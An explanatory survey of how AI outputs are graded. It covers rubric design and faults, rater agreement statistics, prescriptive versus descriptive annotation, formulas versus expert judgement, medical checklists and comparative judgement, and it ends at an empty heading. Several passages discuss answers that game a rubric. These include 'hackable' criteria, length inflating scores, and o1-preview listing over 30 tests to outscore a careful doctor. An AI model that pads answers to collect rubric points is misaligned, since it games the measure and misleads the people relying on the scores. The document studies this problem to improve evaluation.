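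Criteria should also reflect what the user wants, which may differ from the literal request. In one example, a user summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Rubric writers therefore read several model responses and restate the user's purpose in their own words before writing any criteria.

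Rubric authors then test each criterion on the judge. The author grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion against alliteration in a poem failed this test because the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The author fixed it by specifying the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. A factual criterion should include the correct answer, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory.

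Finally, the task should be one that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

Models trained on these rubrics improved, but Mehta and colleagues didn't compare rubrics that followed each piece of advice with rubrics that ignored it, so their results can't show which parts of the method mattered. The advice on testing the judge has the clearest justification, because a rubric writer can see whether a change in wording corrects the judge's verdict.

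### Common faults

Rubric writers need to know what is wrong with their rubrics to benefit from better advice. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, collected 85 rubrics from five sources and had three experts criticise each one. They grouped the criticisms into eight types of fault and revised the definitions until the experts found no new types. The table illustrates each type with the contract summary and gives the share of human-written and model-written rubrics that had that fault.

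| Fault | How it might appear in the contract rubric | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The summary is clear", with no explanation of what counts as clear | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | One ten-point criterion for being accurate, complete and readable | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | "The payment deadline is correct", without giving the deadline | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Requires bullet points that the client didn't ask for | 63% | 20% |
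| Missing criteria | Nothing about the two-page limit | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Separate points for giving the deadline and for stating when payment is due | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | Most of the points are for spelling and a polite tone | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | A point for every risk listed, whether or not the risk is real | 0% | 13% |

The model-written rubrics were more often vague, while the human-written ones more often included requirements that the task didn't justify. Qi and colleagues therefore suggest having a model produce a broad draft and an expert sharpen it, much as Rein and colleagues did. But the two sets of rubrics came from different collections covering different kinds of task, which may account for some of the difference. Qi and colleagues also work for Snorkel AI, a company in this business.

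The experts agreed on 87% of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. They disagreed most over whether a rubric was misaligned or too rigid, because judging this requires a view about which answers should count as good. Rubrics whose verdicts differed from human preferences averaged 3.66 faults, against 3.15 for the others. The difference is small, and counting faults gives a repeated criterion the same weight as a missing one that matters far more.

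A language model can find some of these faults. GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 0.86 at detecting subjective wording but 0 at detecting hackable rubrics. To detect a hackable rubric, a reviewer has to imagine a poor answer that would score well, and the rubric's wording may give little sign that such an answer exists.

### What better drafting can't repair

A rubric writer can fix most of the faults in the table before anyone submits an answer. She can define "clear", split bundled criteria, supply the deadline, and delete duplicates and requirements the client never made. She can also find some missing criteria by going through the client's instructions line by line.

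She can't list every mistake an answer might contain. One summary might invent a right to cancel at any time, while another might give the wrong currency or confuse the supplier with the client. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests how rubrics handle unforeseen errors. The researchers took answers to HealthBench questions from OpenAI's o3 model, used another model to insert errors, and scored both versions. If the verdict on every criterion stays the same, the faulty answer gets the same score as the original. A tie can mean that no criterion covers the error or that the judge missed an error that a criterion does cover, so the researchers repeated the grading with three strong judges from different model families.

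A broad criterion such as "contains nothing that could mislead the client" would cover all these mistakes. But a judge would need to know the contract and the client's business to apply it, and judges would probably disagree about minor errors. The broader the criterion, the closer it comes to the overall judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

The same problem affects good answers that the rubric's author didn't foresee. A summary might advise the client to negotiate a longer payment period before signing, which could be worth more than everything else in the summary, but the rubric has no points for it. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers, with different criteria and weights, would have been no less valid than theirs. An agent's score could therefore depend on which version they wrote.

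A pass-or-fail criterion also doesn't record how badly an answer failed. In DistressBench, models that had fully recognised a crisis still missed at least one recommended resource, such as a specific crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. Researchers read 200 of these conversations and found that the models offered some route to human help in 94.5% and none in 5.5%. The criterion gives zero both for a general suggestion to call a helpline and for no suggestion at all. Splitting the criterion would help, but only for degrees of failure that the rubric's author thought of.

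Adding up separate points also tends to favour long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Longer replies to the same DistressBench conversation tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.43. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved that model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space. A criterion for brevity would penalise padding, but the rubric's writer would have to decide in advance how much extra length to allow for good advice that the rubric didn't anticipate.

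Rubric writers can revise a rubric after seeing real answers, and Chen and colleagues describe methods that derive new criteria from past failures. Like repairs to test suites, these revisions catch only mistakes that somebody has already found. Each revision also changes what a score means, so developers have to rescore earlier answers before comparing them with new ones.

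## How far do experts agree, and what does their disagreement mean?

Developers check LLM judges against human verdicts, but people don't fully agree among themselves. The experts in GDPval agreed on 71% of comparisons, and the physicians who graded responses for HealthBench also fell well short of full agreement. Two raters may differ because one was tired, because the criterion was badly worded, or because they want different things from the work. A developer can correct a tired rater's mistake or rewrite a criterion, but neither will settle a dispute between competent professionals over what a good summary should do.

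### Agreement beyond chance

A team measures agreement by having two or more raters score the same outputs independently and counting how often their verdicts match. Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 contract summaries as pass or fail. They agree on passing 70 and failing 10, and disagree on the other 20. Their raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. But both lawyers pass most summaries, so they would often agree even if each assigned the same number of passes at random.

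Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater passes work. If each lawyer passes 10 of the 20 disputed summaries, each passes 80 in total and fails 20. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the summaries and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means the lawyers achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

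Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad work. If the lawyers had both passed 40 summaries and both failed 40, and their 20 disagreements had again split evenly, raw agreement would still be 0.80. But chance agreement would fall to 0.50, and kappa would rise to 0.60. A low kappa can mean either that the raters are inconsistent or that nearly all the work was good, so they had few chances to agree on a failure. Readers need the raw agreement and the pass rates to tell which. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, handles more.

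### Why raters disagree

Suppose the lawyers disagree about whether a summary "gives each risk its proper weight". One of them may have skipped a sentence. The guideline may be unclear about whether "weight" means the space a risk gets or its place in the summary. The lawyers may not know whether this client usually pays on time, which determines how much the supplier's right to suspend the service matters. Or they may still disagree with none of these problems present, because one thinks a summary should warn of unlikely disasters and the other thinks such warnings distract from likely problems. They disagree about what a good summary is only in this last case.

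*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions from vague ones. An instruction is ambiguous when it gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept like "stereotype". More context, such as facts about a client, would help with ambiguity, and a definition would help with vagueness.

A project can test for each cause of disagreement by changing one thing at a time. If a lawyer reverses her verdict on a second reading, she probably made a slip. If two lawyers agree once they learn the client's payment history, they lacked context. Disagreement that survives a second reading, a clearer guideline and a full briefing is more likely to be real. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they applied to each item, because projects usually lose that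 information. Two lawyers who cite different guidelines for opposite verdicts on the same summary may have found a conflict in the instructions.

These tests take time and can't be run on most large datasets. Spangher and colleagues had 317 million judgments, but their preference model still combines random noise and personal taste in a single residual term.

### One reading or many

A project's designers have to decide before rating starts whether they want raters to agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the two options prescriptive and descriptive. In a prescriptive project, the designers write one view into the guidelines and ask raters to apply it, whatever they think themselves. A social media company needs this approach to enforce its content policy. In a descriptive project, the designers ask raters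 for their own views and keep the differences, as in a survey.

Röttger and colleagues compared the two by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20 and giving each group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
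| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first group's 73.9% agreement looks much better than its kappa because chance alone would have produced about 67%. The third group is the most informative because its members were told to apply criteria, yet they agreed no more than the people who gave their personal opinions, and they disagreed over much the same posts. Detailed guidelines made a difference, but telling raters to be objective and giving them a definition did not.

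In a prescriptive project, raters apply a single view set out in guidelines, so every disagreement is an error to fix, either in a rater's work or in the guidelines. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to that view. But somebody has to choose the view, and writing the guidelines is laborious. Facebook's content guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, and even guidelines that long leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgement.

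A descriptive project doesn't require choosing a view, but it needs many more raters. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. With three raters per text, a two-to-one split could reflect a divided public or one careless rater. Taking the majority verdict would also discard the minority views that the project is meant to record.

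Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate, but they object to datasets whose creators never chose between them. If the guidelines aren't detailed enough to impose one view and there are too few raters to represent the range of views, nobody can tell whose standard the labels express, and a model trained on them will learn a mixture of unidentified standards.

### When two verdicts are both defensible

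A rater may also see merit in both answers but be unable to record this when forced to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine how this affects the selection of LLM judges. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a criterion has several valid interpretations, so a rater could consider more than one rating correct. Developers usually ignore such cases when testing judges. They make each rater pick one answer, combine the raters' choices into a single "gold label", and select the judge that matches these labels most often.

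An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Lawyers decide whether a reader without legal training could follow each of 100 contract summaries. On 60 summaries the answer is clear. On the other 40, all the lawyers think both yes and no are reasonable, but when forced to choose, they answer no out of caution. Judge A gets all the clear cases right and also classifies the other 40 as borderline, but answers yes on them when forced to choose. It matches the lawyers on 60 summaries. Judge B answers no on every borderline summary and gets 15 of the clear ones wrong, so it matches on 85. The usual test selects Judge B, although Judge A never gave an answer the lawyers considered unreasonable.

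Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for a response set, meaning every answer they would accept. Judge A's answers then fall within the set on all 100 summaries, and Judge B's on 85. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice testing performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains why a developer can't recover the missing information afterwards. A "no" from someone who would also have accepted "yes" looks the same as a firm "no", so very different sets of opinions can produce identical data. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with this option led to judges as good as those from three ratings per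 item without it. Careless errors mattered less than the researchers had expected because they affected only the human ratings and so lowered the scores of good and bad judges alike.

A drawback of response sets is that raters can easily avoid a hard decision by accepting both answers, and every judge is then marked right on that item. If raters accept both answers on most items, the test can hardly distinguish one judge from another, and the developer would do better to rewrite the criterion.

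### Criteria that change during grading

Raters differ from one another, and Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people also revise their own standards as they grade. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria for a model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine people who worked with language models in industry tried it, nearly all on extracting named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

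Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw unanticipated kinds of bad output, though EvalGen required them to finish the current round and start a new one first. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Grading first helped, but participants who did so still revised their criteria later, and some went back to change their grades.

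Participants could also mean different things by similar wording. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike". Another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the hashtag character. The check matched the second participant's grades but not those of the first, who had worked out what to ask for only after grading several outputs.

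Raters' standards can drift, which makes agreement harder to measure. A rater who gives the same output different marks on different days may have been careless, or may have learned something in between. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier marks. This would raise the participant's measured consistency but make the marks a less accurate record of their opinion.

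Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. Nine people working on a task the researchers supplied are weak evidence for such a general claim, and someone who had graded thousands of similar outputs might rarely be surprised by a new one. When participants changed "all" to "most" in their criteria, they may have come to understand their own needs better, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. A developer comparing two models would have to regrade all the outputs with the final criteria, or the model graded later would benefit from the lower standard.

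In later practical advice, experts develop the criteria as they grade. The software writer Simon Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, summarised Hamel Husain's method, Critique Shadowing. A domain expert judges whether each output achieved the desired outcome, yes or no, and writes a critique explaining why. The critiques record distinctions that the expert might not have thought to list beforehand. Husain recommends using one expert rather than several to keep the scores consistent. This makes the standard easier to learn, but it also means nobody finds out whether another expert would have disagreed.

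### One health code, many inspectors

The law requires all restaurant inspectors to apply the same criteria, but those criteria can't settle every case. *Does peer review work?*, by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, cites codes that require "adequate spacing" between foods and leave the inspector to decide what is adequate. In New York, where a restaurant failed if it received 28 violation points, some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50. The city assigned inspectors to restaurants at random, so differences between the restaurants are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

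A trial in King County, which includes Seattle, removed those differences. Starting in 2014, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food safety programme, randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two independently scored violations in the same kitchen. Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the paired inspectors cited major items of the code differently in 60% of inspections.

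That figure is the share of inspections, not of items, on which the inspectors disagreed. If an inspection covered twenty major items and two inspectors agreed on each one 95.5% of the time, independently of the others, they would still differ on at least one item in about 60% of inspections. Agreement on single criteria can therefore be high while agreement on the complete score sheet is low, and the same can happen with a long rubric.

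Ho and Elias have given two accounts of why inspectors disagree. In a 2016 article they wrote that inspectors differed in how serious they judged the risks to be and in how they interpreted the code. In a 2019 chapter they wrote that citations differed even when inspectors agreed on the risks. On the second account, much of the disagreement was about how to apply the code, which training can address. A case from Seattle fits either account. Two inspectors watched the same restaurant prepare Caesar dressing with raw egg and disagreed about whether it was a violation.

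Peer review reduced the disagreement among inspectors, but substantial variation remained. The inspectors compared their scores, met weekly to discuss unclear parts of the code, and practised on photographs from the field. The county also wrote standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently. Inspectors in the programme then detected 17 to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite any, so the differences between inspectors shrank. The control group carried on as before. The county made peer review permanent.

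Several of these measures resemble a prescriptive annotation project, in which disagreements show where the guidelines need work. But inspectors also learned things from one another that better wording might not have taught them. One routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer can look clean but be dirty inside. The year before, a slicer that nobody had cleaned inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. Inspectors who read the rule correctly but never look inside the slicer will agree with one another even when it is dirty.

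### What agreement can leave out

The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term construct underrepresentation for a test that covers too little of the quality, or construct, it is supposed to measure, as a spelling test would if it were used to measure writing ability. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, apply the idea to rubrics for creative writing, which can't credit merits that their writers didn't foresee. They conclude that any rubric with a finite number of dimensions must leave something out. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much is missing, and a rubric that leaves out only a little could still be useful.

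Pressure for agreement can lead to criteria that leave out even more of what matters. Suppose the two lawyers keep disagreeing about whether a summary "gives each risk its proper weight", and their manager replaces that criterion with "mentions every clause that involves a payment". The lawyers now agree almost perfectly, since anyone can find the payment clauses. But the new criterion doesn't measure whether the summary leaves the most important risk until its second page.

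A formula from test theory shows how reliability can rise while validity falls. If a rater's random errors have nothing to do with quality, the correlation between her scores and quality equals the square root of the scores' reliability, multiplied by the correlation that error-free scores would have. Suppose error-free scores on the original criterion would correlate 0.90 with the quality of the summary, and those on the replacement only 0.40. With invented reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.95, the results are:

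| Scoring method | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion, one lawyer | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Replacement criterion, one lawyer | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Original criterion, average of four lawyers | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A manager who looked only at reliability would choose the replacement, which is the worst of the three options. Averaging the judgments of four lawyers costs more but improves both reliability and validity. A clearer definition of "proper weight" might do the same for less money, if the lawyers disagreed because they read the phrase differently. Forcing agreement reduces validity only when it removes something relevant to the judgment.

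Raters can also become less accurate while still agreeing with one another. After King County began posting restaurant ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Ho and Elias report that a separate team of contractors, whose observations had no effect on the ratings, found no appreciable change in risky food handling. The inspectors had apparently become more lenient once a citation could affect a restaurant's public rating. If they all did so to the same degree, they would agree as often as before, and only an outside check like the contractors' visits would reveal the change.

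Averaging works when the lawyers apply the same standard and their scores differ only by random error. If half the lawyers want warnings about unlikely disasters and the other half want them left out, summaries with and without the warnings get similar average scores, and a model trained on those averages learns neither preference. The developer could keep two separate scores, or ask the client which kind of summary it wants and add the answer to the guideline.

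## Do written criteria judge better than an expert's overall impression?

A lawyer can score a contract summary by marking separate criteria and adding up the points, or by reading it through and giving it one overall mark. Psychologists have compared these two methods since the 1950s, and medical schools and teachers have compared them too. Some results favor separate criteria and others favor a single overall mark, largely because the fields were judging different kinds of things.

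### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes, such as which prisoners would break parole and which students would succeed in training. An expert might read a prisoner's file and form a view, while a formula added points for facts such as his age and number of convictions. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly every study.

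Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, a person weighs the information informally, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the information into a prediction. Both can start from the same information, including human impressions such as an interviewer's ratings, so the comparison is about how to combine observations. People seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A rubric scored by formula is mechanical in this sense, even when a person judges each criterion.

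*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. The mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two did about equally well. When they do equally well, the formula is still preferable in practice because it costs less to run and gives the same answer every time.

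### How a formula can beat the person it copies

A formula fitted to thousands of real outcomes can beat an expert, and so can one fitted only to the expert's own judgements. In *Man versus model of man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each tried to tell from eleven questionnaire scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's judgements from the scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the formulas matched the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did.

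Robyn Dawes brought these results together with others in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979):

| Method | Average correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to the psychologist's judgements | 0.31 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.34 |
| Formula fitted to actual diagnoses and tested on other patients | 0.46 |

To see how the second row can beat the first, suppose a senior lawyer rates a large number of contract summaries, and a statistician fits a formula to her ratings using a list of features. Each rating then consists of a part that the formula reproduces and a remainder that it doesn't. Suppose also that clients take a test of how well they understood the contract, which gives an outcome to check the ratings against. The lawyer's accuracy is

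r = Ra + √(1 − R²) × b

Here r is the correlation between her ratings and the outcome, R is the correlation between her ratings and the formula's scores, a is the correlation between the formula's scores and the outcome, and b is the correlation between the remainder and the outcome.

Suppose R is 0.8 and a is 0.5. If the remainder is pure noise, because she was tired or had just read a bad draft, b is 0. Her accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, while the formula's is 0.50 because it applies her own policy more consistently than she does.

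But the remainder also contains anything useful she noticed that isn't on the list. If b is 0.3, her accuracy rises to 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and she beats the formula. She does so whenever b is above about 0.17. So whether to replace a judge with a formula depends on how much of what the formula leaves out is knowledge rather than noise.

A formula fitted to a judge's ratings also copies her systematic errors. If she wrongly marks down short summaries, so will the formula. This helps explain why the formula fitted to actual diagnoses did so much better than the ones fitted to psychologists' judgments.

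Dawes's results with equal weights are encouraging for rubric writers because they suggest that choosing the right criteria usually matters more than fine-tuning their weights. He put the cues on a common scale, decided which direction each should count in, and added them up. This works when the cues tend to rise and fall together, because changing the weights then hardly changes the ranking. Fitted weights are better in principle, but with few cases they partly reflect accidents of the sample. When criteria conflict, however, the weights determine which draft wins, as with the two drafts that tied at 0.68 because one omitted a clause and the other invented one.

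Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so the colleague is right to ignore its prediction. But real exceptions are hard to recognise. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

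### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical schools have tested overall judgement on skilled performance, where a list of criteria may leave out more of what an expert knows. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and handle a case at each one, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner ticks items on a checklist, such as "asks about previous episodes", or rates the whole performance on a global scale.

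In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues compared medical students, trainee family doctors and practising family doctors in psychiatric interviews. The practising doctors got higher global ratings than the others but not higher checklist scores. A novice asks every standard question because he doesn't know which answer will matter. An experienced doctor who suspects depression after two answers may go straight to the questions that would rule out other diagnoses, and lose a point for each standard question she skips. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues went back to videotaped interviews by 14 people at each level to work out how the experts' style differed.

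But level of training is an imperfect test of a scoring method. The practising doctors may have skipped questions because they had become careless, and examiners may have rewarded a confident manner. Surgery allows a better test because someone can also inspect the result. Regehr et al. found that experts' global ratings were more reliable across stations than checklists, and better predicted both the surgeon's level of training and independent evaluations of the operation's outcome. Having examiners complete a checklist as well didn't improve their global ratings.

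Some checklists produce inconsistent scores. In an emergency-care course described in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability, and its scores correlated only 0.19 with the global rating. The global rating correlated modestly with a separate knowledge test (0.27), but the checklist did not correlate significantly with that test.

Later research makes the case against checklists look weaker. Across 45 studies of simulated medical tasks, published up to early 2013 and pooled in one review, checklist scores and global ratings had a correlation of 0.76. Raters agreed about equally with each method (0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings). However, global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 against 0.69), and one global scale can be used for many tasks, whereas each task needs its own checklist.

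Wood and Pugh tested the claim about expertise. They pointed out that it rested mainly on two psychiatry stations, and analysed 27 stations taken by internal medicine trainees in their first to fourth years. Global ratings rose with training at only one station where checklist scores stayed flat. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Their trainees covered a narrower range of experience than the original study, which included doctors in established practice, so checklists could still fail at the top of the range. But these results make it hard to maintain that checklists in general can't register growing skill.

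The contents of the list matter a great deal. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with lists of about 20 items for six simulated cases. Four clinicians picked out the items that helped to distinguish between competing diagnoses, and the researchers scored 155 final-year students on the long and short lists. The short lists did better on almost every measure:

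- Accuracy in completing the checklist, measured by kappa, rose from 0.75 to 0.84.
- Item discrimination, which measures how well each item separates strong students from weak ones, rose from 0.28 to 0.42.
- Internal consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.92.

A student can ask about family history out of habit, without knowing what the answer would imply. Points for such questions reward thoroughness and make the score weaker evidence of clinical reasoning. The way examiners score each item may matter too. Most checklists allow only yes or no, but in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, a checklist with five-point items distinguished levels of expertise and was more reliable than the global rating.

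Medical benchmarks for AI can repeat the fault that Yudkowsky and colleagues removed. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* describes a rubric in which one question awards 19 points across 22 items for investigating unexplained weight loss and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient has enough to eat. As an example of the problem, the post cites a plan by OpenAI's o1-preview model that listed more than 30 tests and could outscore a doctor who thought carefully and ordered four.

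### Why preset criteria may not settle a grade

Analytic grading builds a grade from judgements on criteria fixed in advance. The education researcher Royce Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that this method would give many essays and projects the wrong grade even if every marker applied it without error, and that a better list of criteria wouldn't fix the problem. He contrasts it with holistic grading, in which the marker forms a view of the whole work and then explains that view.

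According to Sadler, university teachers often notice that grading by criteria and judging the work as a whole give different results. An essay may be brilliant overall without being outstanding on each criterion, or mediocre overall despite doing well on each one. Many teachers then adjust the marks on the criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. A completed rubric can therefore look like the reason for a grade the teacher had already chosen. Sadler also reports that markers who agree on the grade often disagree about the individual criteria, which makes the rubric a poor guide for a student who wants to improve.

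Sadler traces part of the problem to sampling. Essay rubrics commonly list 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have found more. Any usable rubric leaves out most of them, and a particular essay may be good because of one that was left out. A teacher who notices this can't give credit for it without breaking the promise that only the published criteria will count.

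Sadler proposes a demanding two-part test for a set of criteria. The tester tries to find or write a work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and then one that does well on every criterion but isn't good. The criteria are sufficient only if both attempts fail. A lawyer could apply this test to the contract rubric in an afternoon, using a language model to write candidates for the second part.

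Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he gives no figures for how often the discrepancies occur. He also accepts that nobody has an independent way to validate a teacher's judgement of quality, so when the rubric and the overall impression disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. Teachers tend to trust the impression, but formulas outperformed experienced clinicians. Sadler's argument is strongest as a reason to doubt that a short list of criteria is complete. He exempts technical work where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a method judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

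### Turning choices between essays into a scale

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and chooses the better one from her overall impression, without giving either a mark. Other judges compare other pairs, and a statistical model turns all the choices into a score for each essay. Strict and lenient judges may give the same essay very different marks, but their strictness doesn't affect which of two essays they prefer.

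The usual model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each essay a score, and the probability that a judge prefers essay A to essay B is

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two essays' scores and e is about 2.718. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the probability is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so essays at 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result.

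A program starts with the judges' choices and finds the scores that would have made those choices most likely. Judges don't have to compare every pair of essays. If essay A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C equally often, the model puts A two points above C and predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time. If judges then compared A with C and A won only half the time, no single scale could describe their preferences well. Developers commonly use the same formula to train the reward models in RLHF.

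The scale is relative, so the best essay in a class ranks first whether the class is weak or strong. To compare one year with another, schools need to include essays of known quality. Another objection is that students can't see the assessors' reasons. Gray, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) try to address this with a different statistical model in *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement*.

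No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, used only human judges for most of a decade (No More Marking, *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*). It has since added language models. It first asked a model to mark each script directly, but some of the marks were plainly wrong, so the company switched to asking for comparisons (No More Marking, *Can you find the AI howler?*).

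*The black box of AI assessment* (2026), by Christodoulou and Wheadon, two of the company's leaders, reports on the first year. Two people judging creative writing choose the same essay about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people about 82 to 83% of the time. When the company divided schools between AI and human judges, pupils' scores from one session to the next correlated about as strongly in both groups. In Australian schools, the AI scores rose with age as expected, quickly at first and then more slowly. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements by hand and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

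These figures come from the company that sells the service, and agreement rates depend on which pairs the judges see. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two judges choosing independently between essays one point apart would agree about 61% of the time, and they would almost always agree about essays five points apart. The 85% therefore can't be compared directly with the lower agreement rate among GDPval's experts. Pupils' writing also improves in many ways with age, so a judge that rewarded length or vocabulary could produce much of the same growth curve. Christodoulou and Wheadon recognise that an AI judge could be consistent while measuring only length. They haven't found a way to trick theirs, but they say it still struggles with unusual responses and that they have yet to test it against deliberate gaming.

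For these reasons they have people make about a tenth of the judgements, so that people see every piece of writing twice. Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker (*Principles of AI use in marking*).

### When each method does better

A statistician predicting parole violations can use the actual outcomes to choose weights, drop useless cues, and check afterwards whether the expert or the formula was right. Essays have no such outcome, so the weights in an essay rubric come from the same kind of teacher whose judgement the rubric is meant to improve. Such a rubric can still make grading more consistent, which is what took Goldberg's formulas from 0.28 to 0.31, but it can't provide the much larger gain that came from fitting the weights to real diagnoses.

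Goldberg's psychologists also saw only eleven scores per patient. The formulas used the same scores, so the psychologists could add little except a subtle reading of how the scores combined. A teacher reading an essay sees everything in it, while the rubric covers perhaps ten features. The part of her judgement that the rubric doesn't cover is more likely to contain knowledge, so a formula that discards it loses more.

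Checklists do worst when skilled people reach good results by different routes. If one excellent essay builds a case patiently and another overturns the obvious view in its first line, a checklist that rewards either approach penalises the other. Writing criteria for what every good route must achieve often solves this. For a contract summary, "tells the client that the supplier may suspend the service" is a better criterion than "covers the clauses in the order they appear", because a competent summary could use a different order.

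So the contract summary calls for both methods. The lawyer can list most of the facts the client needs, and checking for them with a rubric will be more consistent than relying on her to spot them when she is tired. Her overall judgement, or a set of comparisons, is likely to be better for assessing whether the summary gives each risk its proper weight, because that depends on how the facts fit together. If the firm also tested clients' understanding, it could find out how much each score contributes and weight the two accordingly.

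### Rubrics and overall scores from LLM judges

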